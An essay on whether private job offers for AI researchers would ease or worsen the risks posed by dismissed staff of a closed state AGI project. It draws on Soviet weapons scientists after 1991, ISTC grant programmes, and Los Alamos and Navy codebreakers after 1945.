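# Would AI researchers' private-sector job prospects ease or worsen the problem of unemployed experts after a state AGI project?

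## What is the fear about unemployed weapons experts?

No government has yet closed a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and as far as the public record shows, none has properly begun one. AGI means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. There is therefore no direct evidence of what the staff would do after a closure. But governments have shut down other secret technical programmes or left them badly short of money, mostly programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Officials found that they had to think about the people as well as the equipment, because inspectors can seal a reactor and count warheads but can do much less about what the experts know.

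The worry that grew out of those cases, here called the unemployed-expert problem, is that specialists who lose their jobs in a sensitive state programme pose three risks, each of which can occur without the others. They may fight the closure to protect their livelihoods, take secrets to a new employer in their own country, or work for a hostile foreign government by emigrating, consulting or simply selling what they know. An engineer who would never speak to a foreign agent may still phone her senator to save the laboratory, which is legal and which she would do before the closure. A colleague with no wish to save the laboratory may join a nearby company and solve its problems with methods he promised to keep secret, perhaps without quite noticing.

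Weapons scientists were vulnerable more because of how states organised their work than because the work involved weapons. A bomb designer had one possible employer. If she applied elsewhere, she could not show anyone what she had done, because her papers were secret and her referees could not discuss them. Her laboratory was often in a remote or fenced town that depended on it, so leaving the job meant leaving town. Some of her skills, such as predicting how a plutonium core behaves under compression, had almost no civilian use. If the laboratory closed, she could lose her home and profession as well as her salary, and the highest bidder for her skills might well be another government that wanted the same weapon. That prospect alarmed Western governments when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and they helped found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) to pay former weapons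 scientists for civilian research.

Experts whose laboratories are in no danger of closing defend their work too. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, urged President Carter in person not to agree to a complete ban on nuclear tests. Outsiders can't easily tell how far self-interest explains such appeals, because the people best able to judge whether a weapon needs testing also have jobs that depend on the tests. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, describes a less obvious arrangement in *Strange Stability* (2026). He writes that Cold War experts at universities and think tanks gained money and power by advising the government, arguing for arms control in public and working for weapons-makers in private. Wilson calls the principle that kept the research money flowing "development without deployment". If he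 is right, an expert can sincerely favour restraint and still have a stake in the programme.

In one large counterexample, scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded an association in November 1945, three months after the bombings, because they thought technical people have a duty to see that others use their work well. The association is now a think tank, the Federation of American Scientists, and its report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) still gives that account of the group's origins. Many of the founders had university posts to go back to, which may have made it easier to speak out.

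### What another job changes

In economics, a person's outside option is the best job they could get if they left or lost their present one. How good it is depends largely on whether their skills are general or employer-specific, a distinction that the economist Gary Becker made standard in the 1960s. General skills are worth about as much to other employers as to the present one, while employer-specific skills are worth something only where the person acquired them. AI work involves both. A researcher who can keep a training run (the long computation that produces a model) stable across thousands of chips can do the same for any company that owns the chips, but one whose expertise is in a single agency's undocumented test software has to build new expertise at another employer.

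Suppose a government pays both of these people $300,000 a year. The first could earn the same at a company, so closing the project would mean only a few awkward weeks for her. The second could earn $120,000, so closure would cost him $180,000 a year, which gives him a financial reason to fight it. A person's financial stake in the project is their current pay minus what they could earn elsewhere, and it is negative if companies would pay them more. People also care about status, colleagues, the mission and, in this field, access to enough chips to do the work at all, so a researcher could be better paid after closure and still lose a good deal.

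Secrets do not fit either of Becker's categories very well. An unpublished training method that works is valuable to every competitor, like a general skill, but the law ties it to one employer. Restricted know-how, meaning knowledge that a former employee may not lawfully disclose or use, can therefore attract extra pay on top of the pay for a person's lawful skills. A buyer may offer that extra whether or not the person has other good jobs available. Having other good jobs available therefore reduces what someone loses when the project closes, but does not necessarily reduce what they could gain by breaking a promise.

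### Who has proposed a state AGI project?

A state AGI project is a government-led programme to build AGI. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prominent case for expecting one in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mainly as a forecast that officials would not leave AGI to start-ups once they understood how powerful it was, and that the United States would have some form of project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He thought literal nationalisation was possible, but expected something closer to defence contracting, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, AI laboratories and cloud companies.

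For the staff, the security rules matter more than the project's legal form. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep Chinese spies from stealing the model weights, the numbers that anyone could use to run a copy of the model. That would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for classified material, and "reduced freedom to leave". AI researchers today can choose among employers, and many can point to published work or a product that the public uses. A project with Aschenbrenner's rules would give them one employer, secret work and a guarded site, which is most of what made weapons scientists vulnerable. Their skills would still have civilian value, though. He expected the companies involved to move on to civilian products once the dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing went from bombers to the 707 airliner.

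Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. *The problem with a ‘Manhattan Project’ for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed the idea. They feared that a state-backed race to superintelligence would bring the great powers into conflict, and preferred research spread across governments, companies and universities. Spreading research that widely would also leave no single workforce for a government to dismiss, though this was not one of their reasons.

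The idea of a government AGI project came up again in March 2026, during a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism reported his remarks alongside a blunter warning from Alex Karp of the software firm Palantir that an industry which threatened white-collar jobs and snubbed the military was inviting nationalisation.

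Most of what people have called nationalisation since then involves public ownership of shares. According to Internazionale's *L’impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026), Altman suggested in July that the leading American laboratories give 5 per cent of their stock to a public fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a national fund that would own 50 per cent of the largest firms. President Trump answered "I might" when *TIME* asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a second-hand report on a cryptocurrency site. His model is the Intel deal, in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the stock and took no seat on the board. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) treats such stakes as nationalisation.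 The word is misleading as a description of what happens to staff, because a minority shareholder without a board seat does not hire researchers, classify their work or close their laboratory. Even the half-share in Sanders's bill would create a state AGI project only if the fund used its votes to direct the research.

A few people want more than shares. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued on 30 October that nobody should leave a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, cited the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company the United States created in the 1930s, as a precedent for public oversight of computing, electricity and data. Opponents had already organised their case by the summer. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial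 Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer wrote that every major technological revolution eventually produces such demands.

Among existing US programmes, the Genesis Mission is the closest to a state AGI project. The Energy Department has led it since November 2025, and its launch drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But the mission mainly applies AI to science, and it has no closed workforce. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026) reports that universities led 168 of the first 278 projects, federal laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit groups four. If the money stopped,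 most of those project leaders would still have an employer, though junior staff on grants might not.

The mission does offer a mild example of how people defend a programme. Its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that he had no bigger priority in his life than Congress, where both chambers had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. It is legitimate for a director to ask for money, but resistance to closure would look roughly like this at the start.

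Two newer government bodies have been set up to study and protect AI, although their names suggest a state laboratory. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, using his administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes it as a task force with 120 days to report on risks, standards and regulation. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that its head, Jay Clayton, compared the government's role to a police officer's. In November the Justice Department added a unit to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the attorney general said at the launch that American innovators would continue to power development. The Democrats' large win in that month's congressional elections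 may produce AI legislation, but in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin sees broad support for measures that would leave companies building the models, namely tighter security at AI companies, export controls, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

### How far does the nuclear comparison reach?

Much of the reasoning about a closed AGI project borrows from nuclear history. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons gives reasons to borrow carefully. Part of her criticism is that the heads of AI companies make grave decisions almost alone, like a president with launch authority, but without a democratic mandate or the checks that surround a president. This criticism has little to do with what happens to employees.

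Gibbons is not writing about unemployment, but some of her other points do bear on them. She observes that AI employees ask for regulation and resign in public to draw attention to the danger. Ackerman cites Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among atomic scientists, according to an essay in Common Dreams, so the way AI staff behave today may not predict how they would behave after some years inside a classified project. Gibbons also notes that company heads answer to investors and that their business depends on spreading the technology fast, whereas nuclear states go to great lengths to keep weapons in their custody. It therefore seems that a researcher who left a state AGI project for a company, unlike a bomb designer who moved to a civilian firm, would be joining an industry with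 strong reasons to use and distribute whatever she knew.

A more basic difference is that the government began the atomic bomb project and ran it throughout, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, while private companies built today's leading AI systems. A state project would probably have to recruit from those companies, so its staff would have former colleagues, and often former employers, outside it.

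### Two opposed answers

One answer to the opening question is that private demand for AI researchers removes the problem. Staff who can find comparable work within weeks have little reason to lobby for the project's survival and no need to sell secrets to pay the rent. A foreign government would have to outbid rich companies at home and persuade researchers to emigrate or break the law. On this view, the weapons scientists' problem was that they had no other employer to turn to, while AI researchers have several. The government might not need to fund anything like the ISTC, because companies would hire the researchers.

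The opposing answer is that private demand would replace the unemployment problem with a faster spread of the technology. Dismissed bomb designers had no legal domestic market for their secrets, but companies would compete to hire dismissed AI researchers for their experience. Much of what these researchers know would be tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which spreads mainly when they change jobs. It would spread even if every researcher found work and stayed loyal. A government that closed its project to slow AI down could therefore end up sending its best people to the firms still racing. Those who took shares in their new employers would also have a new reason to oppose limits on the industry.

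The two answers are largely compatible, since a good salary at home may well keep a researcher away from a foreign programme without keeping a secret inside the agency that owned it. They conflict over how much staff know that companies do not already know, and over whether spreading that knowledge among domestic companies would do serious harm. Both also rest on the assumption that companies would want to hire the staff. That is easiest to accept for Aschenbrenner's few hundred core researchers, but a project with a guarded site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would also employ many other people.

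## What did Soviet weapons scientists do when their pay collapsed?

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons scientists lost most of their income. Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and many of the laboratories stayed open, but this is still the best-documented case of a state that could no longer support the experts it had trained. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes a 2004 lecture in which Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, said that state funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Some of the scientists Ganguli interviewed for *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) remembered salaries of $7 a month, when the average Russian wage was about $26.

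Institutes found new ways to raise money. One in Moscow that had worked on missile defence shrank from more than 10,000 staff to 2,500, and even its managers went three years without pay. It stayed open by renting four floors to Chinese traders who sold leather jackets and furs, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer 2000). Schweitzer had been the ISTC's first director, so he knew the institutes well but also had an interest in defending its work.

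Conditions were still bad at the end of the 1990s. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) reports a survey by Russian researchers of staff in five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month, 58 per cent of experts had taken second jobs, and 14 per cent wanted to work outside Russia. One respondent said he saw no harm in working for whoever paid, since he would not be robbing or killing anyone.

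Evidence from the missile enterprises complicates the idea that poverty pushes people abroad. Only 28 per cent of the experts there had second jobs, about half the share in the nuclear cities, yet 25 per cent wanted to emigrate and 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military complex. Nuclear staff may have been more attached to their towns, or more careful about what they told a stranger. Wanting to work abroad is a weak sign of danger anyway, because most people who want to leave a poor country hope to reach a rich one.

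### Would a grant keep them away from hostile states?

In 2002 and 2003, Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western research grants, 12 per cent had applied and been turned down, and 38 per cent had never applied. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, the countries that worried Western governments (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). The share was 12 per cent among scientists with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest.

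Scientists who had done weapons research were as willing to go abroad as those who had not. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Most respondents approved of limiting weapons researchers' right to work abroad, which would have restricted some of them.

The percentages are slightly inconsistent. If half the sample had grants, 12 per cent of grant-holders and 25 per cent of the rest would average 18.5 per cent, but Ball's lecture gave 21 per cent. The average would be 21 only if grant-holders made up about 31 per cent of the people counted. The published article's abstract gives only the total, "one-fifth", so it does not resolve the discrepancy. Missing answers might explain it, or the 12 and 25 might be estimates adjusted for age and other differences, but these are guesses. The discrepancy amounts to about 15 people in a sample of 602, which is too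 small to reverse the finding that grant-holders were less willing, but is a reason not to treat "half as likely" as an exact measurement.

A larger problem is that Western funders did not award grants at random. They presumably preferred scientists with good records and foreign contacts, who may have been less willing to work for Iran or North Korea before they received any money. One result counts against the simplest version of this objection. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005), a conference paper that shares its title with Ball's lecture, reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness. If grant committees were only picking out able people, and able people were less willing to go, Russian grants should show the same pattern as Western ones. But scientists who already looked to the West would have been more likely to seek Western money, and the comparison can't rule that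 out. Comparing grant-holders with failed applicants would be fairer, but there were only about 70 failed applicants, and the 25 per cent figure combines them with people who never applied.

The survey also missed most of the people who designed nuclear weapons, because Russia's atomic ministry refused access to its institutes. The US State Department's ISTC programme funded the survey to evaluate its own work, and scientists living on Western grants had an obvious reason to give Western researchers reassuring answers.

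The survey question also makes the answers hard to interpret. A respondent who would "consider" a post in Iran might have had a civilian physics department in mind, and might never have tried to go. Others who said no might have been willing if they had received a real offer. Ball and Gerber measured something like openness to an approach, which is useful to know but is not the same as selling a weapon design.

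### A cleaner test of what money does

A grant programme set up by the financier George Soros gives better evidence of cause and effect, although on a different question. In 1993 his foundation announced payments of $500, about a year's salary, to Soviet scientists. It had no time for expert panels, so it set a crude threshold of at least three publications in listed journals since 1988. Applicants who met the threshold and some conditions about income and time spent abroad received the money automatically.

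The crude rule makes the study possible. Comparing scientists with ten publications to scientists with none would reveal little about the effect of $500, because the two groups differ in many other ways. But scientists just above and just below the line should be nearly alike in talent and ambition, and the rule came too suddenly for many people to rush out another paper. If their later careers diverge sharply at the line, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. Since someone with three papers may still be slightly more productive than someone with two, Ganguli's draft also compared how the two groups changed over time.

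The programme reached more than 28,000 scientists. Ganguli (2017) found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and that these effects lasted. Her 2011 draft of the study reports that the individual grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow. Moscow had higher wages, more careers outside science and other sources of funding, so $500 made less difference there. This is some of the most direct evidence from the Soviet case that the effect of a subsidy depends on what else the recipient could be doing.

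Her results on emigration are mixed. The individual payment seems to have reduced emigration, but only from Moscow. A second grant of $1,000, for the research teams of the highest-scoring scientists, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept researchers productive and therefore attractive to employers abroad.

Most of the people in Ganguli's study were basic researchers at places like the Academy of Sciences. She measured their publications, careers and location, and did not observe anyone refusing a weapons job. Her work makes it more believable that modest sums changed what Soviet scientists did with their lives, which lends some support to the causal reading of Ball and Gerber's survey, but it can't show that a grant halved anyone's willingness to work for North Korea.

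### What the scientists actually did

Over 95 per cent of the researchers looking for a new profession stayed in Russia, and the mass exodus that newspapers predicted in 1992 did not happen. According to Schweitzer, few weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities. He estimated that about 60,000 people had hands-on skills that would be useful to a hostile weapons programme. Perhaps a third were still doing weapons work, and another third were in their laboratories looking for civilian uses for their skills, largely on foreign grants. The rest had retired or gone into business.

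The usual outside option was a job unrelated to physics or microbiology. Physicists in Moscow who were repairing video recorders and car electronics said they had turned down approaches from Middle Eastern representatives. These career changes were a disaster for Russian science but a fairly good result for a government worried about proliferation, because a bomb designer who sells furs stops practising and his employer has no use for what he knows.

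The best accounts of recruitment concern biological weapons. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical network, employed about 40,000 people in the Soviet germ-weapons programme, some 9,000 of them scientists and engineers. *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999), by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker, reports that as the money ran out, Biopreparat's laboratory at Obolensk lost 54 per cent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, including 28 per cent of its scientists with doctorates. It also reports that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and that no one knew how many had gone to countries that wanted germ weapons.

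Iranian recruiters toured the institutes and offered as much as $5,000 a month, when senior scientists had nominal salaries of about $100 a month and often went unpaid. Most of those approached refused. Russian scientists told the *New York Times* that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. Schweitzer's figure of a "half-dozen" seems to come from the same journalists, so it is not independent confirmation. An Iranian opposition group claimed that Tehran had signed up several Russians, but it had its own reasons to say so.

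In March 1992, Igor Domaradskij, whom Tucker identifies as a former director at Obolensk, was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The following year he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic inside Russia. He wrote in a 1995 memoir that neither replied. A count of proven sales would leave him out, even though he was willing to sell. A low count can mean that few experts were willing, that few buyers answered, or that intelligence services missed the deals that went through.

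They could easily have missed some. Tucker suspected that foreign governments were hiring Russians for projects inside Russia, or by e-mail, and that other scientists might be selling documents. None of this required a scientist to cross a border. Even the statistics on open travel were unhelpful, because they counted 4,084 Russian researchers on temporary assignments abroad in 1996 but grouped those in countries that worried the West under "other countries".

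Still, there were far fewer known cases than people had feared, or than poverty alone would have predicted. Tucker argues that few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. Schweitzer stresses the scientists' loyalty to Russia and to their institutes, and their awareness of what the weapons could do. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper from the survey of 602, found that a sense of social responsibility was common among the scientists but far from universal, and weaker among the young. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the RAND Corporation, argued more generally that a simple supply-and-demand model of proliferation overlooks the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of cases low. Their criticism also applies to any theory of outside options that considers only pay.

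### How the science centres worked

The ISTC was the main attempt to give these scientists a lawful alternative. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement to create it in 1992, and a sister centre followed in Ukraine. Teams of scientists wrote proposals for civilian research, perhaps on cancer drugs or reactor safety. Their own government had to approve each proposal and certify the scientists' weapons background. The foreign funders then chose among the proposals, and the centre paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, which kept the money from institute directors.

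GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, reports that senior weapons scientists were paid $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. By the end of 2000, the United States had funded work for about 9,700 senior scientists, and all funders together had supported about 21,000, out of a population that the centres estimated at 30,000 to 75,000.

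Tucker puts the grants at $400 to $700 a month, roughly a tenth of Iran's best offer. The centre never tried to match foreign bids. American officials thought the grants were attractive because they let people stay at home. This seems right, given how many turned down ten times as much to leave.

The grants paid for only part of a scientist's time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American projects spent 100 days or fewer on them. The contracts did not bar them from spending their other days on their institute's own research, including nuclear weapons research in Russia, and GAO found that the State Department knew little about what they did on those days. The department replied that monitoring scientists outside their projects would be impractical, and that it kept in touch with many of them anyway. It also believed, on anecdotal evidence, that the funders had reached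 about half of all senior weapons scientists. Four military biology institutes had never submitted a proposal, so the funders could not reach the staff of greatest concern.

One complaint was that the money went to people who had never built weapons. The strongest evidence for this comes from a related scheme, the US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired Soviet institutes with American companies in the hope of creating permanent private jobs. For *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), GAO examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 of the programme's projects. About 54 per cent had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have contributed much to the Soviet effort. Officials at ten institutes said the programme helped them recruit or keep younger scientists. Some of those scientists might otherwise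 have emigrated to the West, but Congress had not funded the programme to prevent that.

The department objected that the auditors had picked their projects by judgement rather than at random, so the results could not be generalised to the whole programme, a limit that GAO acknowledged. Some American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask about weapons work, and on one disputed project they insisted that the participants had been told not to discuss it. Officials at Livermore argued that older colleagues could pass on their expertise to younger ones. That argument would justify paying almost anybody at a weapons institute indefinitely, but it has some merit. Schweitzer thought that most countries seeking weapons already had scientific leaders and needed engineers and technicians who could solve practical problems, and RAND's researchers also warned against watching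 only the scientists.

The ISTC itself looks better on this point. GAO's 2001 audit found that more than half of the people on the ISTC's American-funded projects were senior weapons scientists. But that figure was based on certificates from the scientists' own governments, which the State Department could not check independently.

The promised private jobs were harder to find. The Energy Department claimed 2,790, but at one institute credited with 350, officials could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. The ISTC's early grants ran for a year or two, on the assumption that the Russian economy would recover quickly and then support the scientists. The recovery took longer, and many projects ended without renewal. Economic growth after 1998 achieved much of what the programmes had set out to do. By 2007, officials at 14 of 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that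 salaries were arriving regularly and that there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern.

A harsher critic said in the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that by supporting weapons institutes, the aid had probably undone any good it did. A defender answered that those institutes threatened the United States much less than the programmes of Iran and North Korea did. Both may be right, since the programme aimed to stop expertise from spreading, and it could do that while keeping a Russian laboratory running. But the ISTC would be a poor model for a government that wanted to end AI research altogether.

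### Poor scientists and well-paid ones

The Soviet evidence suggests that a tolerable lawful job at home reduces the temptation to work for a hostile state, though no single part of it proves this. The survey shows an association, Ganguli's study shows that small sums changed careers, and what the scientists actually did is consistent with both. The effect also seems to have been smaller than the programmes' supporters implied. Three-quarters of the scientists without Western grants said they would not consider working in the four countries, so most needed no grant to keep them away, and 12 per cent of those with grants said they would still consider it. Even if the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the answer of about one scientist in eight.

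It is unclear how far this carries over to AI researchers. The Soviet scientists were choosing between perhaps $50 a month and a few hundred, with a rare offer of $5,000. At that level, extra pay buys food and heating, so it may remove a motive that a comfortable person doesn't have. The evidence includes hardly anyone who was already well off, so it can't show whether a researcher earning $300,000 a year would become more trustworthy at $600,000, or what she would do if a foreign government offered several million.

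The jobs were also different, because most of the Russians who found private work left their field for employers who didn't care what they knew about plutonium or plague, whereas AI companies would be hiring for the same field. The Soviet case therefore offers little guidance on the risk that experts take secrets to a new employer at home, since the market for scientists barely existed. It offers only slightly more on the risk that they fight a closure. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* describes Russian scientists as having so little political influence by the time Russia left the ISTC that they could not protect even the centre that had supported them.

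One earlier incident is closer to the AI case, if Domaradskij's memoir is accurate. In 1984, when Soviet pay was still reliable and laboratory security was extremely tight, a military microbiologist named Anisimov transferred to a Biopreparat institute. He stole a sample of the antibiotic-resistant tularemia strain he had developed in his old post and took it with him because he wanted it for his doctorate. He was not poor, and no foreign power had approached him. The theft was discovered through a biochemical marker, and senior officials reportedly covered it up.

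## What happened to state experts whom industry wanted?

American atomic scientists and naval codebreakers had an easier time in 1945 than Soviet weapons scientists had after 1991, because universities and companies at home wanted to hire them. Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state AI programme that ended in the 1990s, also had an easier time, for the same reason. These cases show what officials worried about when their experts had other job options, though none closely matches the closure of a state AGI project. Los Alamos, for example, did not close, although for about a year many of its staff thought it might.

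### Los Alamos after the bomb

The Los Alamos laboratory existed to build an atomic bomb in time to use it in the war, so it lost its purpose in August 1945. Many of its scientists were on leave from universities, and were paid on the principle that nobody should gain or lose by doing war work. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes the laboratory's next sixteen months. Smith was an assistant director there, and the published version leaves out some passages for security reasons.

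Universities were rebuilding their science departments and physicists had become famous, so staff received offers from universities and industrial firms and compared them. All eight leaders of the wartime technical divisions, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, left between 1 November 1945 and 8 February 1946. Senior scientists mostly returned to their old university posts and younger ones went to graduate school, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World*. Despite industry's offers, universities seem to have hired most of the famous scientists.

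On 1 October 1945, Norris Bradbury, who was about to succeed J. Robert Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, told senior staff that about 3,000 people worked in technical activities. He expected to cut the work to about a third of that scale within three to six months. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* also gives a fall from 3,000 to about 1,000, but says the staff had nearly reached that low by October, which is hard to reconcile with Bradbury's count. The laboratory later assigned about 150 people, roughly one-eighth of its staff, to the 1946 nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll. That implies a total of about 1,200, which fits Bradbury's plan better.

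Better jobs were only part of the reason for this. Bradbury based his target partly on housing, since the site had only 488 family homes and civilians would not live in barracks indefinitely. The army was also about to discharge some 1,600 enlisted men with scientific or technical training, most of whom wanted to go home.

Still, the government feared losing the people it needed. According to OSTI's *Los Alamos After the War*, an Energy Department history, keeping staff was the most serious short-term problem for General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. Bradbury wrote him several letters in 1946 about how many technical staff were leaving, as Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues* recounts.

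### What it took to keep the rest

Bradbury told his senior colleagues that the project was now "just another employer" and could no longer appeal to duty. It had to compete with employers that could offer a predictable future, a less remote home and publishable work.

The government's first difficulty was pay. Wartime salary limits still applied at Los Alamos, while rival employers seemed able to offer whatever they liked. Managers made repeated exceptions to the limits until a new salary scale took effect in February 1946. Even then, officials took so long to review each general increase that it was too small by the time it arrived. Some scientists stayed despite better offers, which Truslow and Smith attribute to interesting work, loyalty, a belief that the country needed the laboratory, and the New Mexico landscape.

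Soldiers who agreed to stay at least six months as civilians could get help with an early discharge. In the machine shops, which had employed up to 120 military machinists, about 30 former soldiers accepted civilian jobs. The shops were then so short-staffed that they sent about a fifth of their metal and plastic orders to the West Coast. Living conditions made recruitment harder, especially after the water pipes froze for weeks in February 1946, and Groves paid for better housing and utilities.

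In May, Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would generally stop paying for departing staff to travel home. For months, staff who couldn't decide whether to stay had been damaging morale and making planning impossible. The deadline made them choose, and staff numbers settled. The measure cost little, but it probably worked because most of those who were certain to leave had already gone.

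Meanwhile, the laboratory helped staff leave. It put them in touch with outside employers and made each person at most one counter-offer. It also ran physics, chemistry and mathematics courses so that soldiers and junior staff could resume their degrees. Managers complained because the classes took place during working hours. The courses had 678 enrolments, and students earned credit for 134 of them.

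This was less contradictory than it looks, because the laboratory had to shrink anyway and scientists who left on good terms could return as consultants. Many did return, although some refused to have anything more to do with weapons. In August 1946, 57 people from outside the laboratory attended a conference to discuss its technical programme.

### What the scientists took with them

Scientists who left Los Alamos took their scientific knowledge with them. A chemist who had learned to measure radioactivity there could do the same at a university, and a good deal of the laboratory's research had nothing to do with bomb design. In 1946 the laboratory set up a group to sort its formal reports. By the end of the year, the group had sent about 320 reports through a chain of reviewers and set aside about 700 others as unsuitable for release. Officials approved about 250 for declassification, and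 about 50 of these were published or cleared for publication.

The laboratory also lent declassified reports to former staff, both to help with their research and to show them how much they could now discuss with people who had never had access to secrets. A departing physicist knows both public science and restricted techniques, and may not be sure which is which. Truslow and Smith thought the loans were a valuable security measure. This seems plausible, although they give no evidence that the loans prevented a disclosure.

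Secrecy also made the work less attractive to academic scientists. Bradbury said that many people would rather not learn secrets if they could not use them in a university.

It is harder to tell how well the people who left kept the bomb's secrets. An official history with security deletions is a poor source on leaks, and the Soviet Union had already obtained much of the bomb's design from spies who worked at Los Alamos during the war. Those spies were employed at the time, so their case is little evidence of what people do after they leave. The history does show that the new civilian jobs did not require bomb secrets.

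The government had more trouble keeping the knowledge itself. In August 1945 the laboratory planned a seventeen-volume technical record of what it had learned. By January 1947 it had issued two volumes and two-thirds of another. Many of the people who had agreed to write chapters left and were then unable or unwilling to finish them, while those who stayed had new work to do. Some of the knowledge the government lost this way remained with professors who were busy with other work, and had not gone to a competitor.

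### Who argued for closure, and who stayed

The staff at Los Alamos disagreed about whether to save the laboratory and what it should do. One group, led by one of the laboratory's most senior members, thought it should become a monument and any useful work should move elsewhere. Some wanted it to do only peaceful research, and others thought it had to keep making weapons. Good job prospects may have made it easier for the first group to take its position, but many of these people had just seen their work destroy two cities, and conscience alone might have led them to the same view.

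Because leaving was easy, Los Alamos may also have lost the people who most disliked weapons work. Those who remained after September 1946 had largely chosen to stay, and Atomic Archive describes them as the ones who shared Bradbury's faith in the laboratory. They went on to develop the hydrogen bomb, and by 1954 the laboratory had about 3,000 employees again. A government that wanted to wind down a programme might find that its sceptical experts had resigned and that its remaining advisers believed in the programme.

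The need to compete for staff also affected the laboratory's aims. In August 1946, six senior scientists wrote a policy paper (reprinted in Meade 2016, *The Postwar Laboratory*) urging Los Alamos to hand routine bomb production and testing to other organisations and concentrate on fundamental research, with a programme broad enough "to attract and hold research personnel of the highest qualifications". They had good practical arguments, such as that research suffers when it competes with a factory for the same lathes, but they were also describing the job they would have liked.

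### The Navy's codebreakers become a company

The US Navy faced a similar problem with the mathematicians, physicists, engineers, and chess and bridge masters it had assembled in Washington to break codes during World War II. The Navy Secretary saw them as a national resource and wanted to keep them together, according to Ramsey County Historical Society's *Honoring WWII Codebreakers and the Founding of Engineering Research Associates*. Lindley (2024) writes that when the Navy failed to keep them on as civilian employees, it helped set up a private company where many of them could do the same work under classified contracts.

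Engineering Research Associates (ERA) opened in St Paul, Minnesota, in January 1946. William Norris, one of its founders, came from the Navy unit. John Parker, a Naval Academy graduate whose local aircraft business was looking for new work, arranged the financing. Senior naval officers assured him that the company was necessary, but he had no access to the classified details of its purpose. He still invested $20,000 of his own money and arranged a $200,000 line of credit, according to the VIP Club, which has collected histories of ERA and its successors. By that summer ERA had hired 40 of the unit's technical staff, though this number is only a rough guide because it comes from an unnamed history quoted on tilde.town, a site of personal web pages.

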